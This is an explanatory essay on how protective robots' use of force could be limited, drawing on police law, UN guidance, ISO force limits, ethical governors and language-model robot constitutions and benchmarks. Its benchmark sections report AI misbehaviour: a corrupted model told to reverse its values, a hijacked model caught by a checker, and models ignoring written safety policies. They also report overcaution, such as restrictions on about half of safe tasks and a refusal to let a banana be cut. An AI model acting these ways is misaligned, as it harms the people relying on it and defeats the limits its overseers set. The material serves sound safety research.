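- Presence: the officer uses no force. A professional, unthreatening officer can often deter a crime or calm a situation just by being there.
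- Speech: the officer gives calm instructions, such as a request for identification, and then louder and shorter ones, such as "Stop."
- Empty hands: the officer grabs or holds someone or locks a joint, which are "soft" techniques, or punches and kicks, which are "hard" ones.
- Less-lethal weapons: the officer uses a baton, a projectile, a chemical spray or an electrical device such as a Taser.
- Lethal force: the officer uses a firearm or another deadly weapon, and only against someone who seriously threatens the officer or another person.

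The levels mostly follow the officer's tools, which are a rough guide to harm. A punch ranks below pepper spray, although a punch can fracture a skull. The chokehold that killed Douglas Haar in the Wyoming case involved no weapon. This scale would also underrate the force of a heavy robot leaning on someone, because the robot has no weapon either.

Departments also arrange the levels of force differently. The criminologist William Terrill and his colleagues studied eight departments through site visits, surveys of patrol officers and records of complaints. Some used a ladder, which implies an order, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *William Terrill*. Others used a wheel with no implied order, so lethal force might sit between chemical spray and soft holds. The researchers reached no clear conclusion about the designs.

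### Why many departments dropped the continuum

Critics among police trainers and lawyers object mainly that the ladder suggests an officer should climb it step by step, which makes no sense if a man is already swinging a knife when the officer arrives. They fear that officers will hesitate while they look for the right level, and that lawyers will later demand to know why an officer skipped one. Under the National Institute of Justice's version, officers choose the level that suits the situation and may change levels within seconds, so they don't have to climb step by step. The critics reply that people under stress remember the picture of the ladder better than the qualifications.

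This objection is weaker for a machine, because software can compare every available response at once and will start at the bottom of the ladder only if its designers make it. A machine that follows a ladder can still go wrong if it treats each level of resistance as permission for the matching level of force. Someone who pulls his arm away from a robot has resisted, but he may be no danger to anyone.

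Limits on less-lethal force come mainly from the Supreme Court's decision in *Graham v. Connor* and each department's own policy, according to *Examining Less Lethal Force Policy and the Force Continuum* (2013). Many departments that gave up the force continuum replaced it with the Court's standard that force must be "objectively reasonable".

### What counts as reasonable

That standard comes from the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable seizures. In *Tennessee v. Garner* (1985), a Memphis officer had shot and killed Edward Garner, an unarmed 15-year-old, as he climbed a fence after a burglary in which he had taken ten dollars and a purse. State law allowed the shot because Garner was fleeing arrest for a serious crime. The Court held that police may shoot a fleeing suspect only if they have good reason to believe that he poses a significant threat of death or serious injury to them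 or to others. They must also warn him first if they can.

*Graham v. Connor* (1989) extended the test of reasonableness to all force during stops and arrests. Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, felt an insulin reaction coming on and asked a friend to drive him to a store for orange juice. He saw a long line and hurried out, and an officer who found this suspicious stopped the car. Other officers thought Graham was drunk, handcuffed him and ignored pleas to give him sugar. He suffered a broken foot and other injuries. The Court told judges to consider how serious the suspected crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat, and whether he was resisting or trying to escape. Judges must take the view of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight, and allow for split-second judgments.

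Graham's case shows how easily a medical emergency can be mistaken for misbehavior. The robot that shoved the paramedic made a similar error. A court could apply a test like Graham's to a system that has no beliefs, because the test ignores the officer's motives and compares his actions with what a reasonable officer would have done with the same information.

In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the "moment-of-threat" rule, under which some lower courts looked only at the instant when the officer was in danger. In April 2016, Roberto Felix stopped Ashtian Barnes outside Houston over unpaid tolls. When Barnes's car began to move, Felix jumped onto the doorsill. Two seconds later, with his head above the roof and no view inside, he fired the first of two shots. Barnes died. The lower courts considered only those two seconds and found that an officer clinging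 to a moving car could reasonably fear for his life.

Justice Kagan wrote that the inquiry "has no time limit". Earlier events can make an ambiguous movement look more threatening, or show that it is innocent. Her example of events that made a movement more threatening is *Plumhoff v. Rickard* (2014), in which police shot a driver whose car had almost stopped. The shooting was lawful partly because he had just led them on a five-minute chase, sometimes at over 100 miles an hour, and was still trying to get away.

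A machine that classifies each moment of video separately would repeat the lower courts' mistake. It needs to keep track of whether its user threw the first punch, or whether the supposed attacker has been helping her up for the past minute. It also needs to save the record, because a court will want to see more than the last two seconds.

The U.S. Supreme Court left open whether an officer's own part in creating the danger counts against him, as when Felix stepped onto the doorsill. Designers should not rely on a favorable answer. A robot that stands in front of a moving car has helped create the emergency, and it could have stayed on the curb at no risk to anyone.

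### A standard for judges

The strongest reply to the continuum's critics is that nobody can work out in advance what to do from reasonableness alone. The Court has admitted that there is no "easy-to-apply legal test" for excessive force, and that judges must "slosh" through the facts of each case. Felix had two seconds to make a decision that a judge has months to review. An officer can at least fill the gap with training and common sense, but a programmer who types in "act reasonably" leaves whatever model interprets the words to decide what is reasonable.

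The constitutional standard is also a minimum. In the University of Virginia's *Killer Robots Have Been Approved to Fight Crime*, an expert says that police may use force only to gain control of a situation when there is no reasonable alternative. That is a good rule for a department to adopt, but federal appeals courts have repeatedly held that the Constitution does not require officers to choose the least harmful means. The law of defense of others comes closer to requiring this of a private person. A protective machine built to the *Graham* standard could therefore meet the rule for police and still use more force than its owner lawfully could.

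### Do rules and training change what officers do?

Fixed rules have made a measurable difference, at least to shootings. In 1972 New York City's police department restricted when officers could fire, and the criminologist James Fyfe found that shootings fell by about 30%. Abraham Tennenbaum estimated in 1994 that *Garner* reduced killings by police across the country by about 16%. For milder force, Terrill and Eugene Paoline compared 3,340 incidents in three cities with different policies and found that officers in the city with the most restrictive policy were slower to use force. Because this was not an experiment, other differences between the cities may explain part of the gap.

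The same doubt applies to the continuum, one of eight reforms that the advocacy group Campaign Zero wanted every department to adopt in 2020. The group cited its own finding that large departments with these rules killed fewer people, but a department that writes careful rules may also hire, supervise and discipline its officers more carefully.

The best-known evidence on training comes from Louisville, Kentucky, where Robin Engel and her colleagues evaluated a course that teaches officers to slow an encounter down, keep their distance and talk. The police department trained its patrol divisions in random order during 2019, so the researchers could compare divisions that had taken the course with those still waiting for it. After the training, incidents involving force fell by 28%, injuries to members of the public by 26% and injuries to officers by 36%. The random order makes this much better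 evidence than a comparison of cities, but the study covers only one department and relies on officers' own reports of force. In 2023 the US Justice Department found that Louisville's police had engaged in a pattern of excessive force, so a serious problem can remain even after a large percentage reduction.

None of these studies involved a machine, but they are evidence against the idea that force is too unpredictable for rules to matter. The fall in injuries to officers is also encouraging, because it suggests that people can be patient without putting themselves at greater risk. The Louisville results don't show whether a protective machine could be patient without putting its user at greater risk.

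### What the United Nations asks of police

International standards are stricter than the American constitutional minimum. Under the UN's Basic Principles of 1990, police must try non-violent means first as far as possible, and may intentionally kill only when it is strictly unavoidable in order to protect life. Heyns's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* called for a concerted effort to bring national laws on police force into line with such standards. The standards don't bind households, but they usefully cover what happens before and after force is used, as well as the force itself.

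The United Nations' *Guidance on less-lethal weapons in law enforcement* (2020) applies these principles to batons, sprays, Tasers and similar weapons. It is meant for manufacturers and private security companies as well as governments. The six principles in the advance version (United Nations, 2019) are legality, precaution, necessity, proportionality, non-discrimination and accountability.

Precaution is the principle that American case law most neglects. Under it, officers should delay direct contact with someone if waiting makes violence less likely and endangers nobody. Those who plan an operation must try to avoid the need for force, and those who equip officers should give them a suitable range of tools, because an officer with only a baton and a gun is more dangerous to everyone. The maker of a protective machine would bear most of this duty.

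Several other provisions would suit a machine with little change. Police may not use force as punishment, nor may they use force that is likely to cause moderate or severe injury just to make a passive person obey an order. They must get medical help for anyone they hurt, including suspects, as early as possible. A report on an injury should cover what officers did to avoid force, why they used it, whether it worked and what harm it caused. Testers independent of the manufacturer should assess each weapon's likely effects, particularly on vulnerable people. Training should cover indirect injuries, such as a fall onto a hard floor, which a robot could cause by shoving someone.

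The United Nations does not ban force from a distance, but it warns in its guidance that such force reduces the chance to assess a situation and end it peacefully, and it calls for "an appropriate measure of human control". It says that less-lethal weapons that work by remote control, automatically or autonomously should be authorized only if their normal use is sure to comply with domestic and international law. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the machine. The guidance does not specify what would count as proof, or how much control is "appropriate" when an attack lasts ten seconds.

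Isaacs and colleagues go further and reject lethal autonomous weapons for police entirely, arguing that malfunctions could kill innocent people and that American police already escape accountability too often.

### Powers that a private machine lacks

Isaacs and colleagues distinguish rules that constrain police from rules that empower them to decide which should carry over to police robots. A constraint usually protects people from some harm, such as a needlessly long detention, and the harm is no smaller when a robot inflicts it. A power needs a new justification when a robot uses it. For example, police may pat down a suspect's outer clothing during a stop because a hidden weapon could kill the officer, but that reason doesn't apply to a remotely controlled robot.

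The distinction applies even more strongly to private machines, since most police powers belong to the state. Officers may arrest people, chase them and hold their ground against resistance. The Model Penal Code expressly relieves an officer of any duty to give up a lawful arrest because the suspect fights back. Many states give private citizens a limited power to arrest, but no legislature has given that power to a robot. Legislators have also grown warier of citizen's arrest. Georgia repealed most of its law on the practice in 2021, after three men chased and killed Ahmaud Arbery, a Black jogger.

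Under *Garner*, an officer may sometimes shoot a dangerous suspect to stop him from escaping, even if he is attacking nobody at that moment. A private defender normally may not, because an attacker who runs has normally ended the attack, and the right to use force ends with it. A protective machine should therefore let him go, stay with its user and tell the police which way he went. This may leave a dangerous man at large, but the police are responsible for catching him.

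Resistance also means something different for a machine. Much of the police continuum concerns control, so an officer may use more force when a suspect refuses a lawful order. A household robot has no right to anyone's obedience. If it tells a visitor to sit down and he stays standing, his refusal doesn't justify even a hand on his shoulder. Only danger to its user can justify more force, so a machine's levels of force would have to depend on the threat rather than on disobedience.

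Police also have qualified immunity, which private owners do not. It shields officers from damages unless they violated a "clearly established" right, and judges often demand an earlier case with nearly identical facts. Isaacs and colleagues describe a man who was sitting with his arms raised when a police dog injured him. An earlier ruling had barred police from releasing a dog on someone lying down, but the court did not consider that case similar enough. Designers should therefore be careful with police precedents, because a judgment for the officer may mean only that the law was unclear, and an owner whose robot did the same thing could lose.

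### Fear and the split second

*Graham* makes allowances for officers because they must decide fast and may be in danger. A robot does not fear for its life, and neither does a person operating one from another room. In Stanford CIS's *A New York Lawmaker Wants to Ban Police Use of Armed Robots*, Peter Asaro, the philosopher who opposes violent robots, observes that officers nearly always defend a killing as self-defense, "but a robot has no right to self-defense". He asks why a robot would then be justified in using lethal force.

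Lawyers disagree about whether the constitutional test works when police use force remotely. After the Dallas bombing, the ACLU, a civil-liberties group, said that the choice of weapon does not necessarily change the constitutional analysis, although it feared that police would overuse armed robots. *Remote Killing and the Fourth Amendment*, a law-review comment, argues that the *Graham* standard falls short when police kill remotely. In principle *Graham* is flexible enough, because a reasonable officer sitting safely behind a wall has more options than one facing a gun. But thirty years of precedents concern officers who were facing the gun, and a judge who follows them out of habit will be too lenient toward officers who were safe.

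Distance has advantages. In one call in Chula Vista, someone reported a man waving a gun. The drone's operator saw that the object was a lighter and told the officers before they reached him. Isaacs and colleagues add that an officer usually has to stand close to use a Taser, which rules it out against many armed people, while a robot could get near enough. But they report a worry that when several people share a decision from a distance, each feels less responsible for it.

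Asaro's question has an answer when the robot is protecting someone. A robot defending its user does not need its own right to self-defense, because the user has one. The relevant danger is then the danger to the user, and the robot's calm does not reduce it, so the allowance for haste should shrink but not disappear.

### People who cannot hear or obey

In *Hands up, Don't Shoot!*, Asaro (2016) uses the term "deadly design problem" for the difficulty of designing a robot whose possible actions include violence. He accepts that a system might learn to recognize gestures such as raised hands, but thinks the subtler parts of the legal rules would be much harder to build in. He calls on researchers to stop designing robots that use violent and lethal force on people.

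Human officers can find it hard to tell whether someone is defying an order or cannot hear it. In September 2017, police in Oklahoma City confronted Magdiel Sanchez, who was holding a metal pipe outside his home. They shouted at him to drop it, and neighbors shouted back that he was deaf. One officer fired a Taser and another a gun, and Sanchez died. A machine that treats silence as defiance would make the same mistake, however loud its orders, and it might not understand the neighbors either.

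A person can understand an order and still be unable to follow it. In January 2016, an officer in Mesa, Arizona, shot Daniel Shaver, an unarmed man who was sobbing as he crawled along a hotel corridor. Shaver had been trying to obey a stream of instructions about where to put his hands and legs when he reached towards his waistband. A jury acquitted the officer. Someone who is very frightened, speaks another language, has dementia or is having a seizure may also fail to comply.

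The United Nations requires police policies to give special consideration to children, pregnant women, old people, people with disabilities or mental health problems, and people affected by drugs or alcohol. This is sound, but an officer or a machine often cannot tell who is in these groups. A robot may have information about its user's deafness but none about a stranger at the door. It would be safer to design the robot to assume that any stranger might not have understood its warning. It could repeat the warning with lights, text and gestures, and back away to see whether the stranger follows. Above all, it should never treat a failure to respond as evidence of an attack.

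That covers the man who is only standing there. If a confused man has his hands around the user's neck, the robot may still have to pull him off, using no more force than it needs.

### Could robots use a little force?

In *Terry in the Age of Automated Police Officers* (2020), Ric Simmons takes the possibility of robot officers more seriously than Asaro does. The title refers to *Terry v. Ohio*, the 1968 decision that lets police briefly stop and frisk people on reasonable suspicion. Isaacs and colleagues rely on Simmons for the point about pat-downs. They also cite him when they present the argument that stress and fear impair the judgment of officers who are physically present, so force used from a distance could be more judicious.

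That position leads easily to allowing police robots some non-deadly force. If a robot may stop a suspect but not touch him, he can walk away. A robot that blocks his path or holds his sleeve may also be safer for both the suspect and the officer than having a frightened, armed officer make the stop. *Policing Police Robots* likewise suggests that suspects might suffer fewer injuries if robots helped with arrests. Hamilton and Shackelford (2025) argue in *Robocops to the Rescue?* that fewer face-to-face encounters would reduce police misconduct.

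Asaro's best reply is that police will put emergency tools to everyday use, a worry EFF shares. Stanford CIS reports his example of SWAT teams, which police created for bank robberies and armed riots but now use mostly to serve drug warrants, as many as 60,000 times a year. Police may also come to rely routinely on a robot that can hold a person by the sleeve without risk to officers.

Isaacs and colleagues see a strong case for never arming police robots, but they suggest conditions for places that allow robots to use force. They say the rules should be far stricter than those for officers and should require serious attempts at de-escalation. Legislators might permit force only as a milder alternative to lethal force. The weapon should stay locked until a supervisor approves its use, and an independent public review should follow each use.

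These conditions suit a standoff with a barricaded gunman better than an attack in a kitchen. No supervisor can approve a shove in the second before a knife lands, and the substitution rule would stop a robot from pulling an unarmed man off his wife unless the beating was bad enough to justify killing him. The requirements for de-escalation and later review apply more easily, since neither delays help to the victim. The argument from police stops does not apply, because a private machine has no stop to enforce. If the man at the door walks away, it has no reason to hold him back.

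## How could limits on escalation be written for a machine?

To limit a machine's escalation, its designers need a specification of permitted behavior that is precise enough to test the machine against. The specification must state when the machine may begin using each kind of force, how much it may use and for how long, who must agree, and when the machine must stop.

### A sample specification

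The table gives a specification for a household robot like the one the daughter bought for her father. An operator at a monitoring company can see through the robot's camera. The robot has six levels of response, none of which is deadly force.

| Level | May begin when | Physical limit | Time limit | Human approval | Steps down when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call for help | Any alarm sounds, or the user calls out | No movement towards anyone | Until someone answers | None | The user or operator cancels the call |
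| Warn | An attack is 1% likely | Speech, text and gestures | 5 seconds, then reassess | None | Someone explains, or the people separate |
| Light and sound | An attack is 5% likely | Steady light; at most 100 decibels at anyone's ear | 30 seconds | None | The people separate |
| Block with its body | An attack is 15% likely, and there is room to stand between the people | Slow walking pace; stops on contact; leaves everyone a way out | 1 minute, unless the operator extends it | None, but the operator can cancel | The target moves 2 meters away |
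| Hold or push | An attack is 40% likely, and the target can reach the user | A force limit for each body part; nothing on the head or neck; no holding by the chest; no pushing near stairs | 10 seconds, unless the operator extends it | Required, unless serious harm would come first | The target lets go or backs away |
| Less-lethal device | An attack is 75% likely and threatens death or serious injury | One electric shock, never to the head, neck or chest | 5 seconds | Required every time | The shock ends |

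The percentages are minimum probabilities that the attack is real. For the last three levels, they come from applying the formula for weighing mistakes to an attack that threatens the user's life. The formula weights an innocent person's injury ten times. If blocking, pushing and the shock do 1, 5 and 20 units of harm, it gives 11%, 39% and 72%, which the table rounds up. The minimums would be much higher if the attacker threatened only a punch. The other numbers are only plausible starting points, and some have to fit the user. A flashing light might disorient an attacker better than a steady one, but it can set off seizures in some people with epilepsy, which the father has.

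A robot could meet every condition in the table and still use more force than it needs, so three rules apply at all levels:

1. The robot may not enter a level if it expects a milder one to work in time, meaning before the user suffers serious harm.
2. When the condition for a level stops being true, the robot must leave that level within one second.
3. Silence, disobedience and blows against the robot do not count as evidence of an attack.

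The rule about milder means is the legal requirement of necessity in a form that a programmer can use. Written as logic, it is

enter(n) → not works_in_time(m), for every level m below n

The robot may skip levels under this rule, for example by grabbing the arm of a man who is already stabbing the user.

A robot that ignores silence and disobedience loses some evidence, since a man who carries on through a siren is more likely to be dangerous than one who runs. But he might also be deaf, or trying to save the user's life. Once the siren has failed, the robot can no longer expect a siren to work, so the robot may escalate if it already has enough other evidence that the attack is real.

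### The paramedic again

The father has his seizure, and the paramedic kneels and holds him to the floor. An alarm sounds, and the robot sends the picture to the operator and asks the paramedic what he is doing. He is too busy to answer, and the robot may not treat his silence as evidence against him.

Suppose the software still rates the scene as 60% likely to be an assault. That is high enough to allow a push, and the paramedic is within reach of the user. The rule about milder means prevents the push, because someone held by the shoulders is unlikely to suffer serious harm in the next half minute, and the operator should answer by then. The operator sees the uniform and cancels the alarm, so the paramedic is not pushed even though the robot never recognized him.

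The specification does worse if the father's heart stops and the neighbor starts CPR. She pushes down hard on his chest about a hundred times a minute, which can crack ribs. Software trained to recognize beatings might predict that serious harm is seconds away. The robot would then have no time to consult the operator, and the rules would let it push the neighbor away even though she is the only person keeping its user alive.

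A designer who realizes that a robot could mistake CPR for an assault can forbid it to touch anyone who is compressing an unresponsive person's chest. But the next case will be one that nobody thought of, and the limit on force will then be the only protection left.

### How hard may a machine push?

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published limits for robots that work beside people in factories. Its 2016 technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, lists a maximum force and a maximum pressure for each part of the body, set near the point where contact begins to hurt. It limits pressure as well as force because the same force does more damage through a narrow edge than through a padded surface. A robot may press steadily on someone's chest with up to 140 newtons, about the weight of a 14-kilogram load, but on the face with only 65 newtons. For a brief bump, the force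 limit is twice as high on most of the body, but not on the head or face. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, adopted this approach.

Engineers can test whether a robot meets the standard's limits with a force gauge, and the robot can check continuously through sensors in its joints. But the limits are meant for accidental contact with a worker who wants to get out of the way. An average man can grip with more than 400 newtons of force, so a robot that never caused pain would rarely pull a strong attacker off his victim. Designers who allow more force go beyond the range the standard covers and will have to justify their own numbers.

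The ISO limits also do not cover two of the main dangers. A push that is painless at the point of contact can still knock someone over, and the paramedic's wrist broke from hitting the floor. Pressure that is harmless for a second can stop a person from breathing if it lasts for minutes, as may have happened in the Wyoming chokehold case. The sample specification therefore bans holding anyone by the neck or chest, whatever the force.

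Less-lethal weapons have their own injury measures. To test a rubber bullet, engineers fire it at an instrumented dummy and calculate the "viscous criterion", which is the speed at which the chest wall caves in multiplied by the fraction of its depth the chest loses. They estimate the risk of a projectile piercing the skin from its energy per square centimeter. For electric weapons, both the charge and the duration matter. American police guidelines from 2011 warn that more than 15 seconds of shocks may increase the risk of serious injury or death.

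These measures estimate the risk to a typical adult hit in the intended place, not to a child or to a man who turns his head and is hit in the eye. They also cannot establish whether the shot was justified, which requires a different kind of mechanism.

### A governor between the decision and the weapon

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed an influential early one in the late 2000s with funding from the US Army. He called it an ethical governor, after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. As Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016) explain in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, the governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. It works in this order:

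1. The control software proposes to fire at a target.
2. The governor converts sensor readings and mission data into logical statements, such as that the target is near a medical facility.
3. It checks these statements against prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement for the mission. One violation is enough to block the shot.
4. If no prohibition applies, it looks for a rule that requires the shot. Without one, it blocks the shot anyway.
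5. It searches through the available weapons, aiming patterns and release positions for a combination that would stop the target with the least harm to civilians. If even the best does too much harm, it blocks the shot.
6. After blocking a shot, it notifies the operator and the planning software which rule was at stake.

All of this happens only while a human has authorized lethal force and accepted responsibility for it. If the robot isn't certain enough of the target's identity, it can move to get a better view instead of firing.

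The design team tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one test, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral, and the governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as cultural property. In another, a convoy had stopped between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point that spared both buildings, although the people in the taxi might die. To decide how much harm was too much, it used a table that matched five grades of military importance with four grades of civilian damage. The entries were hypothetical, and people would have to make these judgments about proportionality before the governor could apply them.

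Much of the design would suit a protective machine. It blocks force unless every check succeeds, starting with the prohibitions, and gives a reason for each refusal. But it also searches for a rule that requires the shot, which makes sense only for soldiers, who have orders to attack. A household robot instead needs to test whether force is necessary.

The governor's great weakness is that it depends on the robot having already identified the facts correctly. Arkin and his colleagues assumed that robots would learn to tell combatants from civilians, but acknowledged that existing technology could not do this in most situations. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats this as the fundamental problem, since the right category for a person often depends on context that no existing scheme covers. The same objection applies in the father's apartment. The rule "Do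 not push anyone who is giving medical treatment" is easy to write, but it protects the paramedic only if the robot has already recognized that he is giving treatment.

It is also hard to decide who may switch a rule off. The governor let operators override some constraints, but changing those that encoded the laws of war required two people's permission. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2016) examines operator overrides. A household robot could follow a simpler principle, under which its user or operator may always order less force but nobody in the house may relax a limit that protects strangers.

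Later governors were designed for uses outside combat. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes one that Shim and Arkin built for conversations between patients with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. It detects cues such as raised voices and uses a set of rules to choose a calming remark or gesture. This is close to the "warn" level of the sample specification, where a mistake does little harm. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) proposes a governor for robot arms that combines a learned estimate of risk with explicit rules. That combination seems right, because learned models are better at interpreting a scene and rules are easier to inspect.

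*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) criticizes this whole family of methods for judging single actions or short plans, and proposes keeping a running total of how far a machine has strayed from acceptable behavior. This matters for escalation because ten pushes in a row might each be lawful but together amount to a beating. The sample specification has the same gap, since it limits each push to ten seconds but doesn't limit the number of pushes.

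### Double effect as a formula

Other researchers have tried to encode the moral principle behind the rules. The doctrine of double effect is an old answer to the question of when someone may do a good thing that also causes harm. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, translated it into a formal logic with operators for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. An action passes if it meets four conditions:

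- It is not forbidden in itself.
- Its good effects outweigh its bad ones by more than a set margin.
- The agent intends at least one of the good effects and none of the bad ones.
- The bad effects are not the means to the good ones.

A fifth condition, that the agent would rather not have to act at all, proved too hard to formalize, and they left it out.

The program tests whether a harm is a means to the good effect by removing every statement about the people or things involved in the harm and checking whether the good effect still follows. The researchers tried this on two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill two people. Diverting the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person, passes the test because the two would survive even if nobody were on the side track. Pushing a man in front of the trolley fails because only his body would stop it. Each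 logical check took less than a second.

If the program removes every statement about an attacker, the victim is safe. Hurting the attacker therefore does not count as a means, so the test rightly permits ordinary defense. But hurting Thomson's falling man does not count as a means either, nor does hurting the paramedic once the software has recorded him as an attacker. The test separates people who are the threat from people who would make a useful shield, but it cannot separate the guilty from the innocent.

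The trolley simulation counted each death as −1 and required a margin of 0.5 in favor of acting. On that scale, killing one attacker to save one victim has a net benefit of zero, so the program would forbid it. To get the usual answer, that the killing is permissible, a designer must give less weight to harm to attackers, which means deciding beforehand who counts as an attacker.

*AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) applies the logic to defensive force. In one simulation, an AI system that guards a rifle proves that the shooting would be wrong and locks the trigger. In another, it proves that police may kill the gunman to save four officers, and leaves their weapons working. The proofs took less than one second and three seconds, respectively, on a laptop. Locking a gun is attractive because it stops the attack without touching anyone, but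 the system would have to recognize when an owner is defending himself.

They chose ethical rules over legal ones partly so that the system would still act well where local laws are bad. That choice would be risky for a household robot, because its owner is subject to local law, and proving that a push was ethical is no defense to a charge of assault. The law should set the outer limit on force, and ethical rules can then make the robot gentler than the law requires.

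The logic also needs facts that a robot rarely has. To conclude that it should stop someone, the program needs information about that person's intentions, which a camera doesn't record. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord noted that their 2017 version had no way to handle uncertainty. It also required information about the machine's own intentions. They considered it impossible to verify a system that takes in images and puts out movements with no account of its aims, and asking it for one means trusting the answer. Many of today's robots run on models of roughly this kind.

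### Written rules for robots run by language models

Around 2009, roboticists explained that they could not build Asimov's laws into a robot because "they are in English". Language models can process English, so a designer can now put a constitution like AutoRT's at the start of a model's instructions and ask the model whether a proposed action would break any of the constitution's rules.

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied how well this works in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. In their ASIMOV benchmark, a model reads a situation and an instruction and judges whether the instruction is undesirable. The scenes come from hospital injury reports, science fiction, and pictures with added dangers. The team compared 339 constitutions, some written by people and many generated by a model from the pictures. They tested each one twice,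 the second time after telling the model to reverse its sense of good and bad but still obey the constitution.

With no constitution, the model agreed with human raters 83.6% of the time in the ordinary test and 33.6% in the reversed one. With the best constitution, the figures were 87.7% and 80.9%. Written rules therefore helped a corrupted model much more than an uncorrupted one. The model without a constitution had to answer a vaguer question, which exaggerates the gap somewhat. The best constitution was about 300,000 characters long, far too long for an owner or a legislator to check, but one of 17,000 characters did nearly as well.

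The researchers also had a model amend the rules by repeatedly inventing a situation in which a rule gives a bad result and adding an exception. For example, Asimov's first law would stop a robot surgeon from operating, so the amended law lets the robot injure someone to minimize harm. Amendment improved many constitutions, but ten rounds lowered the average score of Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%. In a protective machine, such an amendment could again keep it from helping the man whom five people are beating.

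Even a short, clear rule can have unintended results. In a live demonstration, a model refused to let someone cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items.

Sermanet and colleagues recommend a separate "safety brain" that checks commands before they reach the robot's body, much as Arkin's governor did. In a test with seven driving situations, they assumed that an attacker had already hijacked the main model. A second model with suitable instructions caught all the dangerous commands.

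Their successor benchmark, *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), tests pictures and video in more depth. The leading models of September 2025 identified the likely injury in written scenarios 92% of the time, but two of them scored 27 and 40 percentage points lower on video. The models also had to identify the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. The best model came within half a second of the human answer in 56% of the videos, and half a second matters a great deal to a rule about what will "work in time". When the instructions stated a physical limit, such as a maximum weight to lift, the models violated it in 39% to 75% of cases.

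Models have become much better at refusing harmful orders. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a 2024 test found that household agents rejected only 5% to 10% of hazardous instructions. In November 2026, Cui, Zhao and colleagues reported in *EmbodiSafety* that the best models almost never went ahead with a harmful task. In their benchmark, a model must choose whether to proceed, proceed with precautions, refuse, ask a question, recover from a failure by itself or hand over to a human. It must also explain the risk and propose a workable next step.

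Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, getting everything right on 56.1% of single images and 61.5% of sequences. Many of the errors were overcautious, and it put unnecessary restrictions on about half of the safe tasks shown in single images. GPT-6 Astra often understood a danger but handled it badly. In sequences that called for precautions, it failed at the last step 27% of the time even after choosing the right kind of response and identifying the risk. A protective machine with the same weakness could recognize the stabbing but grab the wrong arm when it tried to intervene.

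Written limits have also had mixed results on real robots. *LEASH* (2026) gave robots a written safety policy. Four leading models each succeeded safely in 11 of 13 runs on a physical robot, with no observed harm. With Grok 4.7, the robot caused harm in 5 of 13 runs despite the policy, partly because it moved unsteadily. In some simulated runs, Gemini 4 Argon seemed to ignore the policy entirely. A written rule therefore limits a robot only if the model follows it and the robot carries out the model's commands accurately.

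*Tripwire* (2026) tries a different method, in which the model writes its own conditions for interrupting the robot when a person gets in the way. The robot touched someone in 32 of 168 scenes, compared with 86 when it ran without the model. The results depended heavily on which model wrote the conditions. The robot touched a person in 9 of 40 scenes with one model and in 17 with another. For stepping down, the method is a promising addition to fixed limits but too unreliable to replace them.

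*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) argues for starting with the simplest limits, because a model that cannot reliably keep to a numerical limit should not be trusted with a vague goal. It tests whether language models that direct humanoid robots obey numerical limits on distance from people, based on the 2025 edition of ISO 10218. The argument is sound, but passing such a test shows only that a robot can keep its distance. Google's July 2026 announcement, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, reports that the model stops a humanoid when a person comes near and restarts it once the area is clear. That is a good rule for a warehouse, but a robot that followed it at home would freeze when its user needed it to step in.

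### Words that no sensor can measure

The law of defense depends on the words "unlawful," "reasonable" and "necessary," none of which appear in the sample specification. "Unlawful" distinguishes an assault from an arrest, a boxing match or a medical procedure, which may involve the same movements. A jury decides what was "reasonable" only afterwards. Judging whether force was "necessary" requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. The rule about milder means replaces "necessary" with the robot's expectation of what will work, but good data to base that expectation on, such as how often a siren stops a stabbing, would be hard to collect.

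One remedy is to replace each word with a narrow proxy. A designer could replace "unlawful attack" with a list that includes a hand around the user's throat, repeated blows, or a blade within reach. Anyone can read such a list and test a robot against it. Its mistakes are also predictable, so designers can correct them one at a time, as with CPR. But a list covers only what its writers imagined, and people can exploit it. For example, if the robot never touches anyone in a paramedic's uniform, an attacker can wear one to keep the robot from intervening.

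If a human operator makes the decision, the legal wording can stay as it is. She can look at the whole scene, apply the ordinary meaning of "reasonable", and answer for her choice in court. However, she may not be able to respond in time, so the sample specification requires her approval for every shock but lets the robot push without it when serious harm would occur before she could respond.

People can also make some decisions long before an attack. *ARC* (2026) proposes that a named person authorize one particular robot to do one class of task at one site, in addition to separate tests of the AI model and of the complete robot. Whoever authorized the father's robot to push people would have had to ask who might need to hold the father down. His epilepsy was on record, so they could have answered that question months before the seizure.

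The third remedy is to let an AI model judge what is unlawful or reasonable. Only this remedy might handle a case nobody foresaw, and a good model probably would recognize CPR. The benchmarks support this remedy less than their scores suggest. Jindal and colleagues discarded written scenarios on which their human raters disagreed, because a test needs a correct answer, but disputes about reasonable force arise mostly in cases like those. An abuser in the room could also persuade the model to misjudge the situation.

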